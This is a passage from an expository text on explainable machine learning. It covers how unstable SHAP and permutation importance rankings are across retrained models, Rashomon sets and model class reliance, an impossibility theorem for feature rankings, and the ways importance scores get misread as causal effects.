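How stable explanations appear can also depend on the measure of stability. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models on each of 100 random splits of the data to predict whether medical shipments travel by air, and computed SHAP rankings for the first 20 splits. Over all 47 features, logistic regression had the most stable rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most stable top five features, with Jaccard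 similarities of 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for one neural network. The ensembles' rank correlations were lower because many features of almost no importance changed order between splits. An analyst who reports only the top five features should measure how stable that set is.

### Different methods on the same data

In the classification datasets, the average overlap between two methods' rankings was mostly 0.2 to 0.3. Tree-based methods agreed somewhat better with each other, at about 0.4. A linear support vector machine and a logistic regression gave the same prediction for 92% of test rows, but the average overlap between their rankings was 0.34.

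Gan and colleagues conclude that explanations are less stable than predictions. Their evidence supports this only loosely, because the stability scores for explanations and predictions have different scales. With two equally common classes, two random classifiers agree on about half the rows, while two random top-ten lists from thousands of features share almost no features.

These comparisons also mix differences between models with differences between explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) isolated the differences between methods by applying several methods to the same prediction of the same model. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. Most of them judged disagreement by the top features, their order and the direction of their effects. All but one thought the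 raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input. The other four use a neural network's gradients, the slopes of its output with respect to each feature. On a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features.

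The gradient methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly, which is unsurprising because the first group measures how steeply the output changes with a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributes to the output.

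A single method can give different correct attributions for the same prediction, depending on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns half of the prediction to each feature if the baseline is (0, 0), but assigns all of it to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ then changes. The survey therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treatment of missing features, and have small approximation errors before treating a disagreement between them as substantive.

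Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve them. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is especially risky because it can hide unexpected behaviour the analyst should be looking for.

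Rerunning SHAP on the same model can also change the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each prediction five times, each time using a different random sample of 100 rows to fill in missing features. On a large credit dataset, two runs for the same borrower and neural network had different top features in 43% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. The SHAP values changed only slightly between runs, but a slight change is enough to reorder features with similar values. Explanations of confident predictions also varied.

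TreeSHAP avoids this source of variation because it computes exact values for tree models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports identical TreeSHAP results in ten reruns on the same input. Across 20 datasets, however, 77% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three SHAP features.

### Accuracy is no substitute for a stability check

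Gan and colleagues found little connection between accuracy and stability. Within a dataset, the more accurate methods did not generally have more stable rankings. The relationship was significant in only two classification and two regression datasets, and in one of these, a genomic dataset, it was due to neural networks that did badly on both measures. No method was significantly more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate.

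The test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so it doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Each method had results for at most 13 datasets per task, and in regression the fitted line sloped upwards for every method. Within a dataset, the methods often had similar accuracy, which left little variation to compare. Still, an analyst can't infer stability from accuracy, because on several datasets models with nearly the same accuracy had rankings of very different stability.

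### Clusterings and maps

Clusterings were more stable than importance rankings on average, but this comparison is also rough because their stability was measured differently. For embeddings, Gan and colleagues clustered the points on each two-dimensional map and compared the clusters between repeats. They also checked whether each row kept the same neighbours when they added noise to the data. Most methods scored poorly on the neighbour check, and the two checks ranked the methods differently. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row to a few numbers, had the most stable neighbours but the least stable clusters.

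t-SNE and UMAP recovered the known groups well in PANCAN, which measures gene activity in whole tissue samples. They did poorly on a single-cell dataset, possibly because it contains many zeros. This is only one dataset, but biologists use these maps mostly for single cells. Clusters from t-SNE maps agreed fairly well with those from UMAP and PCA maps, with an adjusted Rand index above 0.7, while UMAP and PCA agreed less with each other.

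The study covers only tabular data, so its results may not hold for images or text. It also does not include interaction statistics. The best evidence on those comes from replication tests such as LENS.

### Does an unstable explanation have to be wrong?

Gan and colleagues call stability a prerequisite for reliability, which is right when an analyst wants to describe the population. If two samples from the same population give contradictory feature rankings, at least one ranking is wrong, and an analyst with only one sample can't tell whether hers is.

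The argument fails when the ranking describes a model, because each training run produces a new model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, therefore does not require different models to have identical explanations. Balfaqih and Arief tested whether SHAP had found the features that each model used. Replacing SHAP's top five features with random values from the data changed predicted probabilities by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for five random features. The change was larger for SHAP's top five for every model on all 20 splits with SHAP rankings, including the network whose top five was unstable. The test is somewhat lenient because it uses the same marginal replacement as SHAP, but it is good evidence that an unstable explanation can be faithful to each model.

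*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that where a model's output changes abruptly, no explanation can be both faithful to the model's local behaviour and stable under small changes to the input. For example, if a lender's model rejects everyone below a certain income, a tiny change in income near that cutoff can change both the decision and the reason for it.

Variation in explanations can also reflect limited data. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) computed random forest importance on 100 random splits of several student datasets. For the ten leading features, the standard deviation was at most 12% of the mean score in the largest dataset, but 18% to 41% in a small one. This spread is a useful measure of uncertainty, and the scores would mislead only if one split were reported as the definitive result. Rankings can also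 vary drastically. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that, in models trained on resampled heart-disease data, the two blood pressure readings were at the top of one SHAP ranking and at the bottom of others.

Stability is even weaker evidence that an explanation is right. A method that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable but useless. In data on 236 bees from nine species, Gan and colleagues found that single-linkage clustering, which merges the groups whose closest members are nearest to each other, had a stability of 0.993 but an agreement with the true species of only 0.472.

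A common remedy for unstable SHAP values is to replace the random background rows with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree, 89% of the resulting explanations differed substantially in their top three features from a reference that used all the training rows, compared with 6% for random samples. The explanations differ because using cluster centres as the background changes the Shapley values being estimated.

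Agreement between methods has the same weakness. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a practical sign of robustness, because a shared result is less likely to come from a quirk of one technique. Oh points out that agreement cannot establish that either method is faithful to the model. Two methods can share a flaw, such as marginal replacement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them, which makes agreement partly a product of the training objective.

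Repeating the analysis helps reduce random variation. In a simulation from *RoSHAP* (2026) with ten real signals, a single SHAP run put only four of them in its top 12 and gave almost no importance to the strongest. Combining repeated model fits identified the signals more consistently. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reports that importance scores for an ensemble of models were more accurate and stable than scores for its individual members. But repetition can't remove an error that recurs in every run. Split-based importance was among the most stable measures in the study by Gan and colleagues, but it favours features with many possible split points no matter how many forests the analyst trains.

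## Equally accurate models that rank features differently

Importance rankings change between training runs partly because many models can predict about equally well. A small change in the data or the random seed can determine which of them the training algorithm returns, and each may rely on different features. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. We may therefore learn little about the data from one model's importance scores, because an equally accurate model would have different ones.

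### The range of importance over all good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models together. They first choose a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ as a benchmark. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the benchmark's:

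$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f)]\le \mathbb E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\varepsilon\}$$

*Model reliance* is a version of permutation importance that divides a model's loss after shuffling a feature by its original loss, instead of subtracting one from the other. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature doesn't change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set.

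Suppose floor area and number of rooms each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the price, in suitable units, is area plus rooms plus noise with a variance of 1. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_a$ and $\beta_r$ and expected squared error $e$, the reliance on area is

$$\mathrm{MR}_{\text{area}} = 1+\frac{2\beta_a}{e}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\text{price},\text{area})-\beta_r\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{area},\text{rooms})\big]$$

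The two covariances are 1.9 and 0.9. Moving half a unit of weight from one feature to the other barely affects the predictions and raises the loss by only 0.05, because area and rooms are nearly equal in most houses.

| Model | Expected loss | Reliance on area | Reliance on rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| area + rooms | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 × area + 0.5 × rooms | 1.05 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 × area + 1.5 × rooms | 1.05 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

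If the first model is the benchmark and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, no linear model in the Rashomon set goes noticeably beyond these values. The model class reliance of each feature therefore ranges from 1.5 to 5.1. If the features were uncorrelated, it would range only from 2.5 to 3.3. An analyst who trained the second model would report that area matters far more than rooms, while an analyst who trained the third would report the opposite.

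If the upper limit is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Every good model relies heavily on a feature whose lower limit is high. In the example, the lower limit of 1.5 shows that all good linear models use both features. This would no longer hold at a correlation of 0.99, because a model that leaves out area and gives rooms a coefficient of 2 has a loss of only 1.02.

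The range depends on the class of models and on $\varepsilon$, both of which the analyst chooses, but not on the training algorithm. Fisher and colleagues show how to compute the range for linear models and for kernel regressions, which predict from a row's similarity to a set of reference points. They leave neural networks as an open problem. Their guarantees for finite samples give intervals too wide to be useful, so they resample the data to estimate the uncertainty.

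They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model behind the score, so they studied kernel regressions that predicted it well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion requires at least one of these regressions to rely on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check.

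Model reliance also has the extrapolation problem of permutation importance. Fisher and colleagues' conditional version, which shuffles residuals, has the same problem to a lesser extent.

### Clouds and distributions of importance

A separate range for each feature doesn't show how the scores depend on each other. Area and rooms can each reach a reliance of 5.1, but not in the same good model. Dong and Rudin (2020) therefore proposed the *variable importance cloud*, which plots every good model as a point with one coordinate per feature. In the example, the points would form a downward-sloping band, because models that rely more on area rely less on rooms.

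The Rashomon set can change drastically from one sample to another. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from a simulated dataset of 124 rows and found all the good small decision trees for each. The number of good trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. One relevant feature's importance scores, where zero means no importance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that some good models don't need the feature, while the second suggests that they all do.

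Their solution combines both sources of variation:

1. Draw $B$ resamples of the data, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set $\mathcal R_b$ for each resample $b$.
3. Compute the importance $\phi_j(f)$ of feature $j$ for every model in each set.
4. For each value $k$, find the share of models in each set whose importance is at most $k$, and average the shares over the resamples.

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\#\{f\in\mathcal R_b:\ \phi_j(f)\le k\}}{\#\mathcal R_b}$$

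Every resample counts equally, however many good models it has. If 3 of 10 models in one resample and 1,000 of 10,000 in another have an importance of at most zero, the result is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%. With 738 resamples, the estimate at any given $k$ is, with 95% confidence, within 0.05 of the value that infinitely many resamples would give.

In four simulations, the method separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly, but so did four simpler methods, including permutation importance for random forests. It was better at estimating how important each feature was. Its intervals, computed from one training set, contained the features' importance in the true function on 95% of new datasets. Each competing method almost always missed the true value for at least one feature.

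Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in 14,614 infected cells from two donors. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before, ranked first, with an importance above zero in an average of 78.4% of the good trees. More than a fifth of the good trees therefore did without it, so the gene isn't necessary for a good model, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence that it is. The gene's model class reliance also included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. The result makes the gene a reasonable candidate for laboratory tests, but resampling cells from two people can't show whether the pattern holds in other patients.

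Donnelly and colleagues also prove that their distribution approaches the importance in the data-generating process if models with nearly the same loss as the true process also have nearly the same importance scores. This assumption is harder to satisfy when features are strongly correlated. For example, if two features are exact copies, dividing the weight between them differently changes their importance scores but not the loss.

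The method needs a complete list of good models, which researchers can compute only for a few classes, such as small trees and linear models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a faster way to list trees from best to worst. It also tests how many trees are needed to rank features, by removing each feature and measuring how much worse the best trees become. On a bank dataset, the feature rankings from the best tree and the best 10,000 trees had a rank correlation of −0.22. With the best 100 trees, the correlation rose to 0.64, and on 17 datasets it was at least 0.7. A few hundred trees may therefore be enough for a rough ranking, but the best tree alone can be badly misleading.

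### Why no ranking can match every good model

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn this disagreement into a theorem. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it has no ties.

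The theorem states that no ranking can have all three properties if two models order some pair of features differently. Suppose one model scores area above rooms and another scores rooms above area. A complete ranking must put one of the two higher, say area. If the ranking is stable, it also puts area higher for the second model, which contradicts that model's scores. Putting rooms higher would contradict the first model's scores.

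Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof assumes only that the two disagreeing models exist. It doesn't use correlation or accuracy, so a separate argument is needed to explain why accurate models would disagree.

That argument assumes a symmetry, namely that swapping area and rooms leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping the two inputs of any model that scores them differently therefore gives a new model with the same expected loss and the opposite order, as in the last two rows of the table above. If the training algorithm also treats the two features alike, a trained model is equally likely to have either order.

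Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to make their importance ranking unstable. On a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between training runs. In a loan dataset, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed order, because age was about three times as important.

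It is unclear how different two features must be for equally accurate models to rank them in the same order. Two of the paper's simulations had a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the coefficients, but the flip rate was 48% in one and 0% in the other.

### How boosting favours the feature chosen first

Boosted trees are especially prone to this problem because each tree is trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on area, it removes part of the signal that area and rooms share, so both become less useful to later trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes that area still keeps a slight advantage, because the remaining errors favour the feature the first tree partly captured. Over hundreds of trees, this advantage would add up and give area much more credit than rooms, even if the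 first choice was nearly arbitrary.

They tested this hypothesis on five features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal true importance. As they added trees to a single boosted model, the top feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. When they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the share stayed flat. This is good evidence that the dependence between successive trees matters, and that making one model larger doesn't stabilise its ranking. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they compared.

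In a random forest, by contrast, no tree depends on another's errors, so the credit evens out as trees are added. This may help explain why random forests had some of the most stable rankings in the comparison by Gan and colleagues.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also derives how unequal the credit should be in boosted trees. This result needs much stronger assumptions than the theorem, including that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. It also assumes that, for a pair with correlation $\rho$, the feature chosen first gets a share $1/(2-\rho^2)$ of the splits. The ratio between the two scores is then

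$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26. In the paper's tests, the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Lean verified that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it can't check whether the assumptions describe real boosting software. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on it.

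A reproducible ranking can also be arbitrary. XGBoost, a popular boosting library, returns the same model for every random seed if it uses all rows and columns for every tree. When Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads fixed the seed and trained 50 such models on different 80% samples of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable.

### The survey of 77 datasets

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers examined 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine learning benchmark. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset with different random seeds, ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, and compared every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair's flip rate was the share of models that ranked its two features in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20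 models.

By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. This difference is partly due to the definition, because a dataset with more features usually has more correlated pairs, and one unstable pair is enough to make the dataset count as unstable, even if both features in the pair are unimportant. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure this.

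*The Attribution Impossibility* calls 68% a conservative lower bound because the test has low statistical power. If a pair's true flip rate is 10%, three or more of the 20 models have the less common order only 32% of the time. (The paper also gives a power of 60%, which is correct for a true rate of 15%.) But the test can also overstate instability, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of reaching the threshold. A dataset with 30 such pairs would count as unstable about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that benchmark datasets commonly have at least one unstable pair, but 68% is not a reliable lower bound.

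### Averaging over retrained models

The theorem leaves room for a stable ranking if the analyst accepts ties. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Train $M$ models independently, for example with different seeds.
2. Compute the global SHAP importance of every feature in each model.
3. Average each feature's scores over the models.
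4. Report two features as tied if the difference between their averages is small compared with its uncertainty.

The number of models needed depends on how much the difference between two features' scores varies from one model to the next. If this difference has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. For roughly normal scores, the average puts the two features in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. To keep this probability at or below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, which gives

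$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the mean difference in importance between two features is half its standard deviation, averaging over 11 models is enough to rank them reliably. For the two measures of tumour size, the mean difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so about 120 models are needed. When their importance was averaged over 25 models, their order changed in 30% of comparisons. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, probably because only 50 had been trained, so there was only one possible average.

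An analyst doesn't know $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ in advance, so Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads suggest estimating them from five models. They call a pair unstable if the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error. This threshold is too low for five models, because the estimate of $\sigma$ is uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, two features with equal true importance would be classed as distinguishable about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Which pairs count as unstable also depends on the number of models, since with enough models even a tiny difference becomes significant.

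The full version of DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones, and averages up to 30 of the rest, chosen to differ most in how they use the features. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, it was no more stable than averaging over models that differed only in their seeds. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues report a stability of 0.925 for DASH, 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.376 for the best single model. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training several models independently, which is much easier than the full procedure.

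Averaging feature importance across models can hide how the model in use ranks the features. Suppose a bank's credit model relies heavily on income and hardly at all on debt-to-income ratio. Other models trained on the same data may do the reverse, so the two features look equally important on average. The average fairly describes what models of this kind tend to learn, but a rejected applicant needs to know why the bank's model rejected them.

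The conflict is clearest in a simulation from *The Attribution Impossibility*, in which 25 models scored loan applications. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the bank used. Averaging SHAP values across the models gave every applicant a stable reason, and the paper recommends this method for the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. That recommendation is hard to justify, because a factor identified by averaging may have played little part in the actual decision. For debugging a deployed model, the paper itself recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

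### How much the theorem adds

Much of this was known before. Statisticians have long known that correlated features make regression coefficients uncertain. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and $n$ rows, the variance of the difference between their estimated coefficients is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2)=\frac{2\sigma_\epsilon^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

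Fisher and colleagues had already measured how far importance can vary among good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* also credits Laberge and colleagues (2023) with observing that good models agree only on a partial order of the features. The paper acknowledges in its appendices that its theorem is simple, that it shares no deep structure with Arrow's theorem on voting, and that adding more axioms yields nothing new.

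The theorem's main contribution is to make explicit that an analyst who wants one ranking for all good models must either accept ties or contradict some of the models. A better importance measure can't remove this conflict if good models still disagree under it. By symmetry, any fixed order of interchangeable features is wrong for half of the trained models that rank them.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that their result differs from ordinary collinearity because the order remains a coin flip even with unlimited data. In the house-price example, each feature does come first in half of all samples, however many rows there are, but the difference between the two estimated coefficients shrinks as rows are added. Its standard deviation is about 0.1 with 2,000 rows and about 0.01 with 200,000. A ranking doesn't show how small the difference is. If the analyst instead reports each score with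 its spread over retrained models, readers can see that the two features are practically equal, and she doesn't have to put either of them first.

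## What a score says about causes, and how people read it

An importance score is not a causal effect, even if averaging over many retrained models makes it stable and conditional replacement keeps impossible rows out of its calculation. A predictive model learns which features go together with the outcome, while a house owner or a doctor usually wants to know what will happen if someone changes a feature.

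### A confounder, a mediator and a proxy

Suppose half of a city's houses are in wealthy districts, where the average price is 500,000 dollars and 80% of houses have a burglar alarm. Elsewhere the average price is 300,000 dollars and 20% have one. Alarms have no effect on prices. If the table doesn't record the district, the best prediction is 460,000 dollars for a house with an alarm (0.8 × 500,000 + 0.2 × 300,000) and 340,000 for a house without. With prices in thousands, shuffling the alarm column raises the squared error by 7,200. This score correctly measures how much the model relies on the alarm column, and neither data on more houses nor another random seed would remove it, but installing an alarm would not raise a house's price. The district is a *confounder*, a common cause of the feature and the outcome.

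A score can also understate a feature's effect on the outcome. Suppose each square metre adds 2,000 dollars to the price, and a loft conversion matters only because it adds 20 square metres. A model that includes floor area does not need a column that records conversions, so that column scores zero, even though converting a loft raises the price by 40,000 dollars. Floor area is a *mediator*, a feature through which another one affects the outcome. Importance methods change one column and leave the rest alone, whereas a real conversion changes both the conversion column and the floor area.

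A *proxy* carries information about the outcome without causing it. If the annual property tax is 1% of a house's assessed value, a model can predict the price almost perfectly by multiplying the tax by 100, and the tax will rank as the most important feature. If the city halved the tax, the model would halve its predictions, but real prices would probably rise because the houses would be cheaper to own.

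Molnar and colleagues give a simulated example in which a linear model explains 94% of the outcome's variance:

$$\hat y \approx 0.33\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$$

All five features look equally important, but $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ do not cause the outcome. One process that would produce these weights is

$$Y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_4 = Y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_5 = Y + x_3 + \text{noise}$$

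with the same amount of noise in each equation. The model then has three equally good estimates of $Y$, namely $x_1+x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5-x_3$. It averages them, which gives every feature a weight of one third, with a minus sign for $x_3$. In this process $x_3$ has no connection with $Y$ at all. The model uses it only to clean up $x_5$.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes the best-known real case, a 2015 project by Caruana and colleagues to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Their model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.857, which means it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived 85.7% of the time. But it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

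The association was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment than others and died less often as a result. The model would still have been dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of those with it, and that intensive treatment cuts the rate for asthmatic patients to 5%. If every asthmatic patient got intensive treatment, the records would show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. If a hospital then used these rates to send low-risk patients home, asthmatic patients would lose the treatment that had made their risk low, and 20% of them would die.

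Held-out records could not have exposed this problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. The researchers noticed it when they examined how the model used its features, and they removed the asthma association before anyone deployed the model. They recognised the pattern as wrong because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. If the same error involved a less familiar feature, researchers could easily mistake it for a discovery.

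### When a curve can be read as an effect

Under some conditions, a model summary does equal a causal effect. The *adjustment formula* from causal inference gives the average outcome if someone sets feature $j$ to $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_j = x,\, X_{-j})\,\big]$$

An ideal model under squared error predicts the inner expectation, so the right-hand side is that model's partial dependence curve. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that the equation holds if the other features satisfy the *backdoor criterion*. Roughly, the other features must account for every common cause of the feature of interest and the outcome, and the feature of interest must not affect any of the other features.

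For the burglar alarm, this works once the table includes the district, and the partial dependence curve is then correctly flat. For the loft conversion, the analyst has to leave floor area out of the model, because the conversion changes it. For the property tax, no choice of other features helps, because the tax depends on the house's value. A model without floor area can't show the effect of floor area, so the analyst needs different models for different causal questions. This is a strong reason not to read one model's ranked list as a list of causes.

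Learning about associations requires less. Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps:

1. State the question as a property of the population.
2. Check that an ideal model, together with the distribution of the features, would determine the answer.
3. Define a summary that computes the answer from a model.
4. Estimate that summary from the available data.
5. Quantify the error that comes from the imperfect model and from the limited data.

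As an example, they examined how students' maths grades relate to their Portuguese grades. A neural network that used all the recorded features had a squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. They averaged the network's predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades and found that the expected maths grade depended strongly on the Portuguese grade between 8 and 17 out of 20. Few students had grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there were wide, mostly because a new training sample would change the network. The intervals also rely on the assumption that the training algorithm finds the ideal model on average, which nobody can test.

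This curve uses conditional replacement, so it reflects everything that tends to accompany a good Portuguese grade. It can't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. The network is also unnecessary here, because the researchers could have averaged the students' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure, and advise against it when a more reliable method exists.

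### A stated question and an error rate

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that researchers often publish explanation methods without saying what question the methods answer. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a function. It reduces a model, a data distribution and sometimes a particular row to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a dataset to one number. Such a statistic has an *interpretation* only if it formalises an intuitive concept and its link to that concept is clear.

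They describe two ways to establish that link. Researchers can show that several independent definitions are equivalent, as happened with computability, or that only one formula has all the properties any answer should have. The first way doesn't work for feature attribution, because the methods give different results. Shapley's axioms look like an argument of the second kind, but they don't determine which game to use.

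Bordt and colleagues compare attributions with p-values, which scientists often misinterpret even though they have a precise meaning. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but people read it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Readers make a similar mistake when they assume that a zero attribution for a protected feature such as race means a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues would measure fairness directly instead.

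Their criticism applies better to the word "importance" than to every score with that name. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error increases when a feature's values are shuffled, and readers go wrong when they take the score as a measure of something broader.

A well-defined score also needs an error rate. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim is supported when it passes a *severe* test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. The usual output of SHAP or LIME hasn't passed such a test, because it comes without any estimate of how often it would be wrong. For instance, the slope of LIME's line depends on how wide a region around the input the line is fitted to, and a user who sees only one slope isn't warned that another width could reverse its sign. For the function $x^3 - x$ at zero, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.85 if the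 data extend half a unit to each side and +1.4 if they extend two units.

Molnar and colleagues describe several related pitfalls:

- **Explaining a model that predicts badly.** They fitted three models to data from a known curved function. The linear model's partial dependence lines could not bend, and an overfitted random forest produced jagged curves. A support vector machine, which had low error on both training and test data, came closest to the true curves.
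- **Ignoring uncertainty.** They trained a random forest on 100 rows in which one feature had no effect on the outcome. A single partial dependence curve could still suggest an effect. Ten forests trained on new samples gave visibly different curves.
- **Testing many features at once.** With 50 useless features and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, if the tests are independent.

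Analysts can deal with these pitfalls by checking held-out error, retraining the model and correcting for the number of tests. These steps don't show whether a feature causes the outcome, so an analyst who took all of them could still wrongly conclude that burglar alarms raise house prices.

### How researchers and data scientists read the scores

Misreadings are common in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and judges that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the world, not just about the model. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Some of the wording it criticizes is ambiguous, such as a claim that Shapley values "identify and rank" relevant features, so other reviewers might get different figures.

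They also tested how often this reading would be right. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, trained the best model they could find on each, and compared its SHAP values with the function that had generated the outcome. On average, the SHAP values were mostly right about both the direction of effects and the ranking of features, but in the worst cases the rank correlation with the true ranking fell to about 0.5. Higher model accuracy helped but did not guarantee a correct ranking. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another, although the two models' accuracies differed by no more than three percentage points.

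Wang and colleagues trained ten good models per dataset and measured how well their SHAP rankings agreed. Rankings that agreed more also tended to match the truth better, with a correlation of 0.79. For agreement between the models' predictions, the correlation was only 0.09. Disagreement between rankings is therefore a reason to distrust them. Agreement is weaker evidence in real data, which may have hidden confounders that the simulations lacked. For example, if the district is missing from the table, every good model will rely on the burglar alarm, so their rankings can agree and still be wrong.

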